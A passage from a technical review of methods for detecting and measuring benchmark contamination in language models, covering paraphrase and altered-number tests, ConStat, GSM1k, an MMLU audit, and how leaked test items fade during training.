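Lau and colleagues' method works with text alone, but only if the service lets the tester write the beginning of the model's reply. Some providers have withdrawn this option. When the researchers tried the method on Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 93% of the replies without added texts addressed the user instead of continuing the document, and the results were meaningless. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 did continue the text, but their scores for probable training data were close to those for texts from 2026. The researchers think the method loses sensitivity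 as models improve, because the added texts can change few predictions when a model already predicts most tokens correctly.

| Test | Closed model? | Main weakness | What it adds to a diversity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram search | No, needs training data | Misses rewording | Direct evidence that an item was present |
| Perplexity, Min-k% | Rarely | Confuses predictable text with seen text | Can detect exposure too light for recitation |
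| Order test | Rarely | Misses reworded or scattered items | A known false-alarm rate for the whole benchmark |
| CoDeC | Rarely | Cannot separate test items from similar training items | Shows familiarity with the benchmark's style and content |
| Question completion | Yes | Misses partial or reworded memories | Separates recall of an item from skill at solving it |
| Hidden option | Yes | Some options are easy to guess | Works where answers are too short to vary |

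*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, concludes that no single method covers every type of contamination. It recommends that testers record in the audit which clean items they used for calibration and the time between the benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff.

Question completion is the most useful addition to a diversity check for a tester who can see only the model's text output. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time and can also finish the question from its opening words, memorisation is a much better explanation than the question being easy. If the answers are nearly identical but the model cannot finish the question, it may have found the question easy or learned a reworded version.

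Testers should choose carefully which part of an item the model is asked to complete. In BoolQ, which supplied 34 of Hakim's 115 items, the passages come from Wikipedia, so a model may be able to finish a passage without having seen the benchmark. Only the question that follows the passage can show that the model has seen BoolQ itself, and many of these questions are short enough to guess. Testers would therefore need to run the same test on new questions about equally familiar passages for comparison.

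## What do reworded and new questions reveal?

A model that can finish a benchmark question from its opening words has memorised the question, but it may also be able to solve others like it. Tests with reworded and new questions check for that ability by comparing the model's benchmark score with its score on items whose wording or answers it cannot have memorised. If the two scores are close, the benchmark score is a fair guide to how the model will do on similar questions, whatever its training data contained. A lower score on the reworded or new items means the benchmark score is inflated, though not necessarily by memorisation.

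### ConStat

Comparing the two scores directly can be misleading, because the second set of questions may be harder. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) proposes a test that corrects for difficulty by running other models on both sets. It defines contamination by its effect, as artificially high performance that doesn't generalise. Because this definition doesn't depend on whether a model saw the test questions, "inflation" is a clearer name for what ConStat measures. A model that trained on every test question isn't contaminated in this sense if it does equally well on new ones. Contamination can also arise without any exposure to the questions, for example when developers try many versions of a model and keep the one with the highest benchmark score.

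The test has five steps:

1. The tester chooses a reference benchmark, which can be a reworded copy of the original, a set of new questions of the same kind, or a different benchmark for the same skill.
2. The tester runs a set of reference models on both benchmarks. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 models and added an imaginary one that guesses at random.
3. The tester fits a curve, H, that converts a score on the reference benchmark into the expected score on the original. The curve matches the lowest score on one benchmark with the lowest on the other, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on.
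4. The estimated inflation is δ = (score on the original) − H(score on the reference benchmark).
5. The tester repeats the calculation many times with randomly resampled questions and reference models, to see how much δ varies by chance.

The scores in this example are invented:

| Model | Reworded benchmark | Original benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model A | 30% | 35% |
| Reference model B | 50% | 56% |
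| Reference model C | 70% | 74% |
| Reference model D | 85% | 88% |
| Tested model | 60% | 78% |

The tested model scores 18 points higher on the original benchmark than on the reworded one, but the reference models also score 3 to 6 points higher, so the rewording probably made the questions a little harder. If straight lines join the reference scores, a model with 60% on the reworded benchmark should get 65% on the original, halfway between reference models B and C. The estimated inflation is therefore 78 − 65 = 13 points. Suppose 95% of the resampled estimates are below 20. ConStat's lower confidence bound is then 2 × 13 − 20 = 6 points, which is above zero, so the inflation is statistically significant at the 5% level.

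ConStat measures inflation only relative to the reference models. If contamination had raised every reference model's score on the original benchmark by as much as the tested model's, the curve would include that gain and δ would be about zero.

To validate ConStat, Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on four benchmarks under varying conditions, which gave 61 usable contaminated models. With reworded questions as the reference, ConStat detected 89% of the 46 models trained on the original wording. With new questions written by GPT-4 Turbo, it detected 98% of all 61, while the best rival method detected 71%. The researchers had trained each model on only half of a benchmark, so they could measure the true inflation as the gap between its scores on the two halves. ConStat's estimates correlated strongly with this gap (r² = 0.94).

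Contamination estimates depend heavily on the reference benchmark. Among the models trained on GSM8K, comparison with reworded questions failed to detect exactly those that had trained on rewordings or made only one pass over the data. For the GSM8K models it did detect, estimated inflation was on average 2.28 times as large with new questions as the reference as with reworded ones. Much of these models' gain from contamination therefore carried over to the reworded questions.

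Comparing a model's scores on two benchmarks for the same skill can wrongly suggest contamination. With MathQA as the reference, the GSM8K score of Microsoft's small model Phi-2 appeared inflated by 36 points. But MathQA required the model to choose an option immediately, while GSM8K let it write out its working, and Dekoninck and colleagues suspected that this difference explained the apparent inflation.

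### What memorisation predicts

Martha's crayon problem illustrates three kinds of change. In a paraphrase, Tom might have 18 marbles, lose half and then get 20 more, which leaves the answer at 29. In an altered version, Martha might start with 24 crayons, which changes the answer to 32. A new item would be an unrelated story problem that takes the same number of steps to solve.

| How the model answers | Paraphrase | Altered number | New item |
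|---|---|---|---|
| Recites a solution tied to the exact wording | Often fails | Gives 29 or fails | Gets no help from memory |
| Has linked the question's meaning to its answer | Gives 29 | Often gives 29 | Gets no help from memory |
| Has learned a reliable method | Gives 29 | Gives 32 | Succeeds about as often |
| Reasons unreliably | Sometimes fails | Sometimes fails, but seldom with 29 | Sometimes fails |

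A fall in accuracy fits several rows of the table. The old answer to an altered question is more specific evidence of memorisation, because a model that miscalculates is unlikely to arrive at exactly 29. Practice on thousands of similar problems produces the results in the third row, so none of these tests will detect it if the new items are of a kind the model has practised.

### Light rewording changes too little

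Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of rewriting benchmark questions. They took ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters that had passed three contamination tests, and fine-tuned each on the original questions. For every rewrite they measured two things question by question: how often it changed whether a clean model was right, and how often contamination still changed whether the model was right. A good rewrite would keep both figures low. These are averages for MMLU after three passes over the test questions:

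| Change to the questions | Rewrite changed a clean model's result | Contamination changed the result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 14.8% |
| Synonyms | 6.5% | 14.1% |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 12.8% | 13.5% |
| Six changes combined | 31.4% | 11.1% |
| New question asking for analysis of the same concept | 33.4% | 3.6% |

Swapping in synonyms removed almost none of the effect of contamination. The new questions removed most of it, but a clean model got a different result on a third of the items, so the new questions no longer measured quite the same thing. For example, one original question asked for the products of a simple acid-base reaction, and its replacement asked how that reaction compares with others of its kind. The combined rewrite also introduced errors. In one case, it added to the question "At what age can you vote?" that the voter was in the United States, which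 made the original answer wrong.

A paraphrase test can therefore give a false all-clear. If accuracy holds up after light rewording, the model may simply have recognised the question.

### Does the model still give the old answer?

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, changed one number in grade-school problems from GSM8K and counted how often models still gave the original answer. They used only problems that a model had answered correctly without any written reasoning in at least one of ten attempts. Such answers could come from memory or from what the researchers call latent reasoning, calculation inside the network that never appears as text.

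On the English problems, a 32-billion-parameter model based on Qwen2.5 gave the original answer to 32% of the altered questions when it had to answer immediately, and to 20% when it could reason first. On paraphrased questions, it was right 81% of the time without reasoning and 99% with it. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models had memorised some answers but mostly recomputed them.

The figures for old answers are upper bounds on memorisation. About 10% of the edits left the correct answer unchanged, and the scoring appears to have counted a match if any of ten attempts gave the old answer. The fall to 81% on paraphrases is also hard to interpret, because the researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly. It would have got some of these wrong on a second try even with the same wording.

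A similar test can use altered instructions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an audit of Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench, which uses hidden tests to check a coding agent's work. In 23.3% of attempts, the model's output included grading rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. When the auditors edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model still applied the original rule. The output of its predecessor, Kimi K3, never included a hidden rule. A repeat of the audit found apparent hidden rules in the output on 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for Kimi K3.

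Some of these rules could be guesses. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, and the model listed the vocal ranges that the hidden test used. It could have known them without seeing the test, because many textbooks give standard ranges for four voices. The evidence of memorisation is stronger when a model follows a rule that the task now contradicts, because a guess based on the instructions would lead to a different rule.

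### New questions of matched difficulty

The best-known set of matched new items is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues built to resemble GSM8K (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Human writers saw three GSM8K problems and, without help from language models, wrote new ones that took a set number of steps to solve. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the answers differed. They also dropped problems until the answer sizes matched those in GSM8K. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained.

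Several checks suggested that GSM1k matched GSM8K well. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. People solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.36 from GSM1k. Two models whose training data predate GSM8K did about equally well on both.

The most affected models scored 8% lower on GSM1k, and nearly all versions of Phi and Mistral showed some drop. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or none. When accuracy is around 75%, the sampling error in the difference between two sets of this size is about 1.7 points, so chance could explain a drop of 2 or 3 points but is very unlikely to explain one of 8.

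Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger drops on GSM1k (Spearman's r² = 0.36). This correlation links the drops to memorisation but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Even the affected models could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, dropped 6% but still answered more than half of GSM1k correctly.

The leading models' scores didn't drop on the new problems, but their training data may still have included the old ones. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and the researchers doubted that its developer had kept the old problems out of only that model's training data. They thought it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems of this kind even if it has seen the old ones.

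Grade-school arithmetic is now too easy to separate the best models, and later studies have used harder tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports results on 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and on versions with changed requirements or starting code. On the changed versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper attributes this to training aimed at the benchmark, which need not have included the test items. But the changes may also have made the tasks harder. The two drops are similar, at 13.3 and 15.8 points, and by ConStat's logic a reference model that has had no such training is needed to tell these explanations apart.

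New questions also need protection to stay new. Zhang, Da and colleagues kept GSM1k private, but they had to send the questions to companies to test closed models. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that a recent publication date does not guarantee that a question is new, because the question may repeat older material.

### The 2026 audit of MMLU

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* combined the hidden-text test of MMLU described earlier with a web search and a paraphrase test. The search covered 513 questions, nine from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. A question was flagged if the top five search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This flagged 13.8% of questions overall and six of the nine in philosophy (66.7%).

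The web is only a stand-in for training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched DCLM-baseline, an actual training corpus, and counted 27.7% of MMLU's entries as contaminated. The audit also reports that contamination raised accuracy by 3 to 5.4 points, depending on the category. It calculated this gain, rather than measuring it, by multiplying the reported accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4, so the estimate would be the same even if no model had memorised anything.

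For the paraphrase test, GPT-4o rewrote another 100 questions in two ways. One version used different wording, and the other also replaced key names with descriptions. The table shows accuracy:

| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Described indirectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
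| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

The average drops are 5.1 and 7.0 points. If a rewrite changes the result on 20 of 100 questions, the standard error for one model is about 4.5 points. The drops of about 14 points for Llama and Qwen are therefore too large to be mostly chance, but smaller ones could be.

GPT-4o improved by 8.9 points on the paraphrases it had written. Dekoninck and colleagues warn that questions written by a model are likely to be easier for that model and may be harder for others. DeepSeek-R1's 29.2% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in how the audit collected or scored its answers. The audit's figures also conflict, because its breakdown by subject implies an average of 66.0% on the original questions, which would make the second drop 11.5 points instead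 of 7.0.

The audit gives thin evidence for its claim that accuracy fell most in the most contaminated subjects. The largest drops were in professional law and moral scenarios, neither of which is among the 15 most contaminated subjects it lists. The audit's supporting figures are for related subjects such as accounting and philosophy.

The hidden-text figure of 72.5% combines tests of very different strength. On average, models reproduced a hidden wrong option exactly for 14.2% of questions and reproduced at least half its words for 45.8%. They supplied a missing word from the question for 47.4%. The audit compares this 47.4% with the chance of picking the right word at random from the whole vocabulary, but a model can often infer a missing word from the rest of the sentence.

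DeepSeek-R1 had no exact matches on either test but had the highest rate of partial matches, 76.6%. The audit describes this as a special form of memorisation. A simpler possibility is that the scoring program scored R1's long reasoning instead of its final answer. A long text would share many words with the hidden option but never match it exactly. That could also explain R1's low accuracy.

The audit's 72.5% cannot serve as an estimate of memorisation because the audit did not include unseen questions, which would have shown how much models can guess. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) did include them, giving Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 a hidden-option test on newly generated questions and on three older benchmarks. All three models guessed the hidden option substantially less often on the new questions. They still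 guessed some correctly, probably because the options followed a pattern.

### Cutting off the written reasoning

All these tests can miss memorisation if the model is capable enough to solve the altered questions too. *The Illusion of Reasoning* tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on GSM8K's training problems, which the model's developers had used. With full reasoning, the model solved 95.8% of the original problems and 96.2% of versions with different wording and numbers. When it had to answer immediately, it solved 42.3% of versions with only the wording changed and 33.2% of those with both changed.

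The paper's test uses this difference. A language model writes an altered version of each question, with a new story and new numbers of similar size, and two other models check the solution. In one original, a stack of six books is 12 inches thick with 80 pages to the inch, so the average book has 160 pages. The altered version has five notebooks, 15 inches and 90 pages to the inch, so the average is 270 pages. The tester then makes the model being tested give its final answer immediately. With open models, the tester writes the start of the reply, up to the point where the answer goes, and with closed models, the tester asks for only the answer. A model that does better on the originals has probably memorised some of their answers.

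The table shows accuracy without written reasoning. Both models had trained on the MATH problems, but GSM1k was released after their training data was collected.

| Model | Questions | Original | Reworded, same numbers | Altered numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH, training set | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GSM1k | 16.0% | – | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH, training set | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
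| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM1k | 23.3% | – | 22.2% |

Much of the advantage survived rewording, as it would if the models had linked the meaning of a question to its answer. Replacing the numbers in a question could make an immediate answer harder even for a model that had not memorised the question, because people who write problems may choose numbers that are easy to handle mentally. The GSM1k rows are an important control for this, and they show no such effect. Human raters also judged about 94% of the altered questions to be as difficult as the originals.

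The test also detected contamination from reworded problems when the researchers deliberately fine-tuned the Qwen model on six paraphrases of each of 2,172 olympiad problems. Without reasoning, the model then correctly answered 26.7% of 1,000 of the original problems, compared with 16.7% of the altered versions. There was no convincing difference on problems kept out of the training.

The paper converts the p-value of the difference into a "contamination confidence":

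B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

Confidence = B / (B + 1)

If p is above 0.37, the confidence is set at 0.5, which means no evidence either way. The confidence is an upper limit on the probability of contamination, assuming even odds beforehand. A p-value of 0.05 gives only 0.71, and 0.01 gives 0.89.

The researchers then tested released models on GSM8K's test set and MATH-500. GPT-4o scored 55.7% on the original GSM8K questions and 53.0% on the altered ones, with a confidence of 0.86. On MATH-500, it scored 38.0% on the originals and 32.9% on the altered questions, with a confidence of 0.98. GPT-5.1's gap between original and altered questions was 1.2 points on GSM8K and 2.0 points on MATH-500, with a confidence of about 0.55 on both.

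A confidence near 0.5 does not rule out contamination. Qwen2.5-Math scored 34.0% on the original MATH-500 questions and 32.4% on the altered ones, which gave a confidence of 0.52. Yet Wu and colleagues had found that a closely related version could complete more than half of these questions word for word. Token probabilities revealed the contamination with a confidence above 0.998, but GPT-5.1's tester had only its text. The method also depends on closed models following the instruction not to reason. GPT-4o reasoned anyway on about 6% of the original MATH-500 questions, and future models may comply less.

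A positive result shows that a model has memorised answers, but it doesn't establish that the model's reported score is inflated. With full reasoning, the Qwen model did no better on the GSM8K problems it had trained on than on the altered ones, so ConStat would not have detected a problem. The distinction matters less for Hakim's multiple-choice results, because short answers leave a model less room to reason.

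### Other reasons for a drop, or for none

Faulty rewrites can sharply lower the scores of models that reason well. In 2024, researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to grade-school problems, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. They took this as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with newly written remarks and found a similar fall. But many of the remarks were not clearly irrelevant. One stated that three of a player's baskets had later been confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change the total.

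GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 remarks to be irrelevant. On the questions with those remarks, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 2 points, which could be due to chance. The drop also disappeared when a second, less strict model selected the remarks and kept 36% of them. Anyone who uses rewritten questions therefore needs to check each one, preferably without knowing which ones the models got wrong.

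Comparison with reference models can correct for a rewrite that makes questions harder for every model, but not fully for one that hurts some models more than others. A model that reasons unreliably may fail when a story becomes longer or the numbers harder to work with, even if it has memorised nothing. The wrong answers help to distinguish this from memorisation, because only a model that has memorised the original question should repeatedly give the original answer.

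Leaked paraphrases cause the opposite error, because a model that has seen them may pass a paraphrase test from memory. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that reworded questions, fragments of solutions and online discussions can remain in training data after a developer has removed exact copies. Altered numbers are safer, because a developer who trains on altered versions is unlikely to choose the tester's exact combination. *The Illusion of Reasoning* trained Qwen3-8B on three paraphrased and three renumbered versions of each question. Without reasoning, the model then answered 39.2% of the originals but 28.6% of the tester's altered versions.

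Hakim selected the 115 items because small models beat large ones on them, so the small models' accuracy would probably fall on almost any rewrite, whether or not they had memorised the answers. A fair test would apply the same selection rule to new questions and then rewrite both sets in the same way. If the small models had memorised the benchmark answers, their accuracy should fall more on the benchmark items. When a rewrite changes the correct answer, a model that repeats the old one gives useful evidence of memorisation on the 13 GSM8K items. The evidence is much weaker on the 34 BoolQ items, because the answers are yes or no and any wrong answer to a reversed question is therefore the old one.

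## How much of a score can contamination explain?

A model may have trained on benchmark items without scoring higher as a result. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, searched two pretraining datasets for text that overlapped with 13 benchmarks. They flagged up to about half of COPA and SIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning, but found no measurable effect on the scores of any of seven models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that an estimated 52% of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, was contaminated, with virtually no effect on performance.

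Contamination can explain an odd result only if the gain it produces is large enough and occurs in the models and on the items that show that result.

### Model size, copies and total training data

Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Contamination Paradox*, treat contamination like a drug. The dose is the share of pretraining tokens that come from the benchmark, and the response is the benchmark score:

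Dose = R × B / D

Here R is the number of copies, B is the number of tokens in one copy, and D is the total number of training tokens. The response depends on the model's capacity (its number of parameters) and on what the paper calls incentive, which is how much memorising the test set reduces the training loss. If memorisation lowers the loss on benchmark tokens by ΔL, it lowers the average training loss by about dose × ΔL.

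In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments with MATH, scores rose sharply at around 100 copies of the benchmark, which made up 2% of the largest model's training tokens. If memorisation lowers the loss on those tokens by 3, the average training loss falls by 0.06. Spreading the same 100 copies over 16 times as much text would cut their share to 0.13% and the reduction in average loss to 0.004.

The same exposure can have very different effects on different kinds of benchmark. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, pretrained models on web text with questions from seven benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, inserted at random positions. They then compared accuracy on these questions with accuracy on 10,000 others that they had held back. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard rule of thumb:

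| Parameters | Held-back questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Bordt and colleagues' 350-million-parameter model gained 11 points from four copies. Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model was almost the same size and trained on about as much text, yet ten copies of MATH barely changed its score. The answer format probably explains much of the difference. Bordt and colleagues' models only had to give the right option a higher probability than the others, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues' model had to write out MATH solutions, which can run to hundreds of tokens. A few copies might therefore explain a lead on a multiple-choice benchmark but not on one that requires written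 solutions.

### How leaked items fade

Bordt and colleagues also found that the gain can disappear with more training. In the table, twelve copies raised the smallest model's accuracy by 15 points. When they trained a model of that size on 15 times as much text, with the copies still spread throughout, the gain was within the margin of error. In another run, they inserted all the copies early and then trained on new text for five times the standard amount. By the end, even questions with 144 copies had no advantage.

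The same effect appeared in a larger model, OLMo-7B. Adding four copies of each question partway through pretraining raised accuracy on four benchmarks by 17 points on average. The next 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain. About 2 points remained on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense, and no significant gain remained on the other two. OLMo-1B forgot faster. The two models' forgetting curves matched when the larger model was trained on 5.9 times as many new tokens, which is also the ratio of their parameter counts.

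*The Contamination Paradox* explains both the large gains and their disappearance by the dose. A few copies matter in a short training run but make up a negligible share of a long one. Dose explains much of the pattern, but it also matters when a model sees the copies. When Wei and colleagues inserted test items only in the first quarter of pretraining, the final model had not memorised them. When they inserted the items only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when the copies were spread throughout.

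Weight decay, a standard part of training, helps to explain the forgetting. At each step, it shrinks every parameter by a small fraction, γλ, where γ is the learning rate and λ is the weight-decay setting. If both stay constant, the direct contribution of an earlier update after T more steps shrinks to

w = (1 − γλ)^T

With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% of an update remains after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues found that their smallest model forgot even faster than this formula implies. They applied the same reasoning to published training settings and estimated that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. These estimates are rough, because an early update can influence later ones, and they did not test forgetting in models larger than 7 billion parameters.

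Because the effect of contamination fades with further training, pretraining contamination is a weaker explanation for small models beating large ones. Suppose a developer trains models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on the same 15 trillion tokens. Both receive the same dose of contamination, but the small model has less capacity and, judging by the OLMo results, forgets after less new text. Any lasting gain should therefore favour the large model. Contamination during fine-tuning is a more plausible explanation, because it comes late in training and a few items can make up a large share of a small dataset.

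### Estimated performance gain

Researchers with access to the training data can estimate the effect of contamination by dividing a benchmark into flagged and clean items:

Estimated performance gain = accuracy on all items − accuracy on clean items

Suppose a search flags 400 of 1,000 items. The model answers 320 of the flagged items correctly (80%) and 360 of the 600 clean ones (60%). Its overall accuracy is 68%, so the estimated gain from contamination is 68 − 60 = 8 points. Multiplying the share of flagged items by the difference in accuracy gives the same result (0.4 × 20 = 8).

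The result depends on how much overlap it takes to flag an item. The method that worked best overall for Singh and colleagues scores each item by the share of its tokens in the longest passage it has in common with the training data. For each model and benchmark, they chose the threshold that maximised

z = estimated gain / (σ / √N)

where σ is the standard deviation of the item scores and N is the number of clean items. In the example, σ is 0.47, N is 600 and z is 4.2. Choosing the threshold this way favours large gains, including some that are due to chance. It also means that the gain helps to determine which items count as contaminated, so it isn't independent evidence that contamination had an effect.

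Singh and colleagues estimated that contamination raised the 65-billion-parameter Llama 1's scores by 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and by 18 on HumanEval. Their estimates for the smaller Pythia models were mostly between 2 and 8 points. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) also found that larger models seemed to benefit more, although contamination did not always improve scores.

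An estimated gain is only a correlation, and it is misleading if the flagged items are easier or harder than the clean ones. In the example, the true gain depends on how well the model would have done on the flagged items without contamination:

| Flagged items compared with clean ones | Accuracy on flagged items without contamination | Estimated gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | 45% | 8 points | 14 points |
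| Equally difficult | 60% | 8 points | 8 points |
| Easier | 75% | 8 points | 2 points |

Testing a comparable model that has not seen the benchmark can show whether the flagged items are easier. If that model also scores 15 points higher on the flagged items than on the rest, difficulty accounts for 0.4 × 15 = 6 of the 8 points.

Unequal difficulty is a realistic concern, since Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data. Rewording questions can also change their difficulty. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* reports that clean models scored about 21 points higher on HellaSwag's original questions than on paraphrases, because the rewording had made the questions harder. This gap was as large as the one in deliberately contaminated models, so the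 paper reports every result after subtracting a clean model's gap.

The estimate also fails if a search flags almost every item, because too few clean ones remain for comparison. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports this problem for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A search can also miss contamination, such as reworded test items in the training data. If those items raise accuracy on the supposedly clean group too, the estimated gain will be too low.

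### How semantic duplicates affect unseen items

Spiesberger and colleagues' study of "soft contamination", their term for training on semantic duplicates, suggests that such misses are common. They found duplicates for every MBPP item and 76% of the CodeForces problems. The CodeForces figure is probably too low, because they searched only 1% of the pretraining data and examined only the closest matches to each problem.

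They also estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training texts a model sees would be semantic duplicates of a particular MBPP item. Among the 0.1% of training texts most similar to an item, 40% were duplicates, and 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004.

To measure the effect, they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or semantic duplicates of half of each benchmark, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original items from both halves and on a related benchmark. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

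| Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, semantic | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrased | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| MBPP, exact | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, semantic | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of that test set.

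A second experiment used the estimated rate of 4 duplicates per 10,000 texts. The researchers fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 examples, replacing 500 with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR items, four per item. After ten passes, these models scored higher on the other 125 items than models trained on clean data, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. For Olmo 3, however, the contaminated and clean versions were indistinguishable on these items after five passes, and the clean version's accuracy then fell by 6.4 points.

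The rate is realistic for MBPP, whose short exercises resemble a lot of ordinary code, but the researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. Duplicating all 125 items at once also meant that 5% of the fine-tuning data resembled MuSR. The experiment shows how this rate could affect scores on a benchmark like MuSR, but it doesn't measure how much contamination has raised actual MuSR scores.

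Wei and colleagues found much less transfer. One copy of a test item in pretraining was enough to raise accuracy on that item in three benchmarks, but accuracy on unseen items mostly stayed the same or fell. They trained their models on questions and answers without worked solutions, scattered through at least 100 billion tokens. Spiesberger and colleagues trained theirs on detailed solutions from a stronger model during a short final stage, which gave the models more to learn from and less time to forget it.

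### When does the gain count as learning?

Comparing the gains on the seen and unseen halves separates recall of particular items from other improvements. For exact duplicates of MBPP, 14.2 of the 16.6 points gained were specific to the seen items. For MuSR, the gains on the two halves differed by less than one point. Duplicates of the seen items were only practice problems for the unseen ones, so the model must have learned something that also applied to the unseen stories.

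Whether that counts as a real improvement depends on what the score is meant to measure. A model that has learned to solve MuSR-style stories will be useful to someone who needs such stories solved, but if its skill is limited to that format, the score overstates its general reasoning ability. Spiesberger and colleagues call it "shallow generalization" when a gain extends to unseen items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

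The evidence that the MuSR gain was shallow is weak. The related benchmark was TrueDetective, a set of detective stories. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it before fine-tuning, and guessing would score about 24%, so the stories may have been too hard to reveal an improvement. After fine-tuning on semantic duplicates of MBPP, accuracy on HumanEval rose by 11.7 points, which looks more like learning to program than a shallow gain.

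It is also unclear whether the training texts had to be duplicates to produce the gain. Fine-tuning on the non-duplicate texts most similar to MuSR items barely changed accuracy, but none of those texts were MuSR-like problems. A better control would be newly written MuSR-style stories that don't match any test item. If these helped as much as the duplicates on the unseen half, the gain would come from practice with the format.

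### What would it take to explain a gap?

If model A leads model B by G points and they would otherwise score the same, contamination must account for

G = f_A × (m_A − u_A) − f_B × (m_B − u_B)

For each model, f is the share of items it has memorised, m is its accuracy on those items, and u is what its accuracy on them would have been without memorisation. Suppose A scores 78%, B scores 68%, and only A has memorised anything:

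| A's accuracy on memorised items, without and with memorisation | Share of the benchmark A must have memorised |
|---|---|
| 68% and 100% | 31% |
| 68% and 88% | 50% |
| 80% and 100% | 50% |
| 95% and 100% | Impossible (200%) |

If B is also contaminated, explaining A's score requires A to have memorised more of the items. If B had perfectly memorised a random 20% of the items, its accuracy without memorisation would be 60%, and A would need to have memorised 45%.

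Large differences in contamination seem uncommon. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* examined 47 public models on four benchmarks. Models had an unusual advantage on the original questions over both paraphrases and new questions in only 3 of the 188 model-benchmark pairs. The largest advantage was Qwen1.5-110B-Chat's on GSM8K, at 16.4 points over paraphrases and 6.1 over new questions. Ranking the models by accuracy on paraphrases gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy on the original questions (rank correlation 0.997).

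In a simulation, the paper raised accuracy on half of the items for half of the models. The rankings changed noticeably only when the increase reached about 16 points, which would add 8 points to those models' overall scores. But the leaderboard had 47 models of widely varying ability, and a much smaller gain can reverse the order of two models that are 2 points apart.

Hakim's gap is much larger. Under the standard prompt in the brevity experiment, the small models scored 84.4% on the 115 inverse items and the large ones 40.2%. If the small models would otherwise have matched the large ones, they would need to have perfectly memorised about 74% of the items (85) to score this high. Under the brief prompt, the scores were 81.3% and 66.5%, so they would need to have memorised only 44% (51 items).

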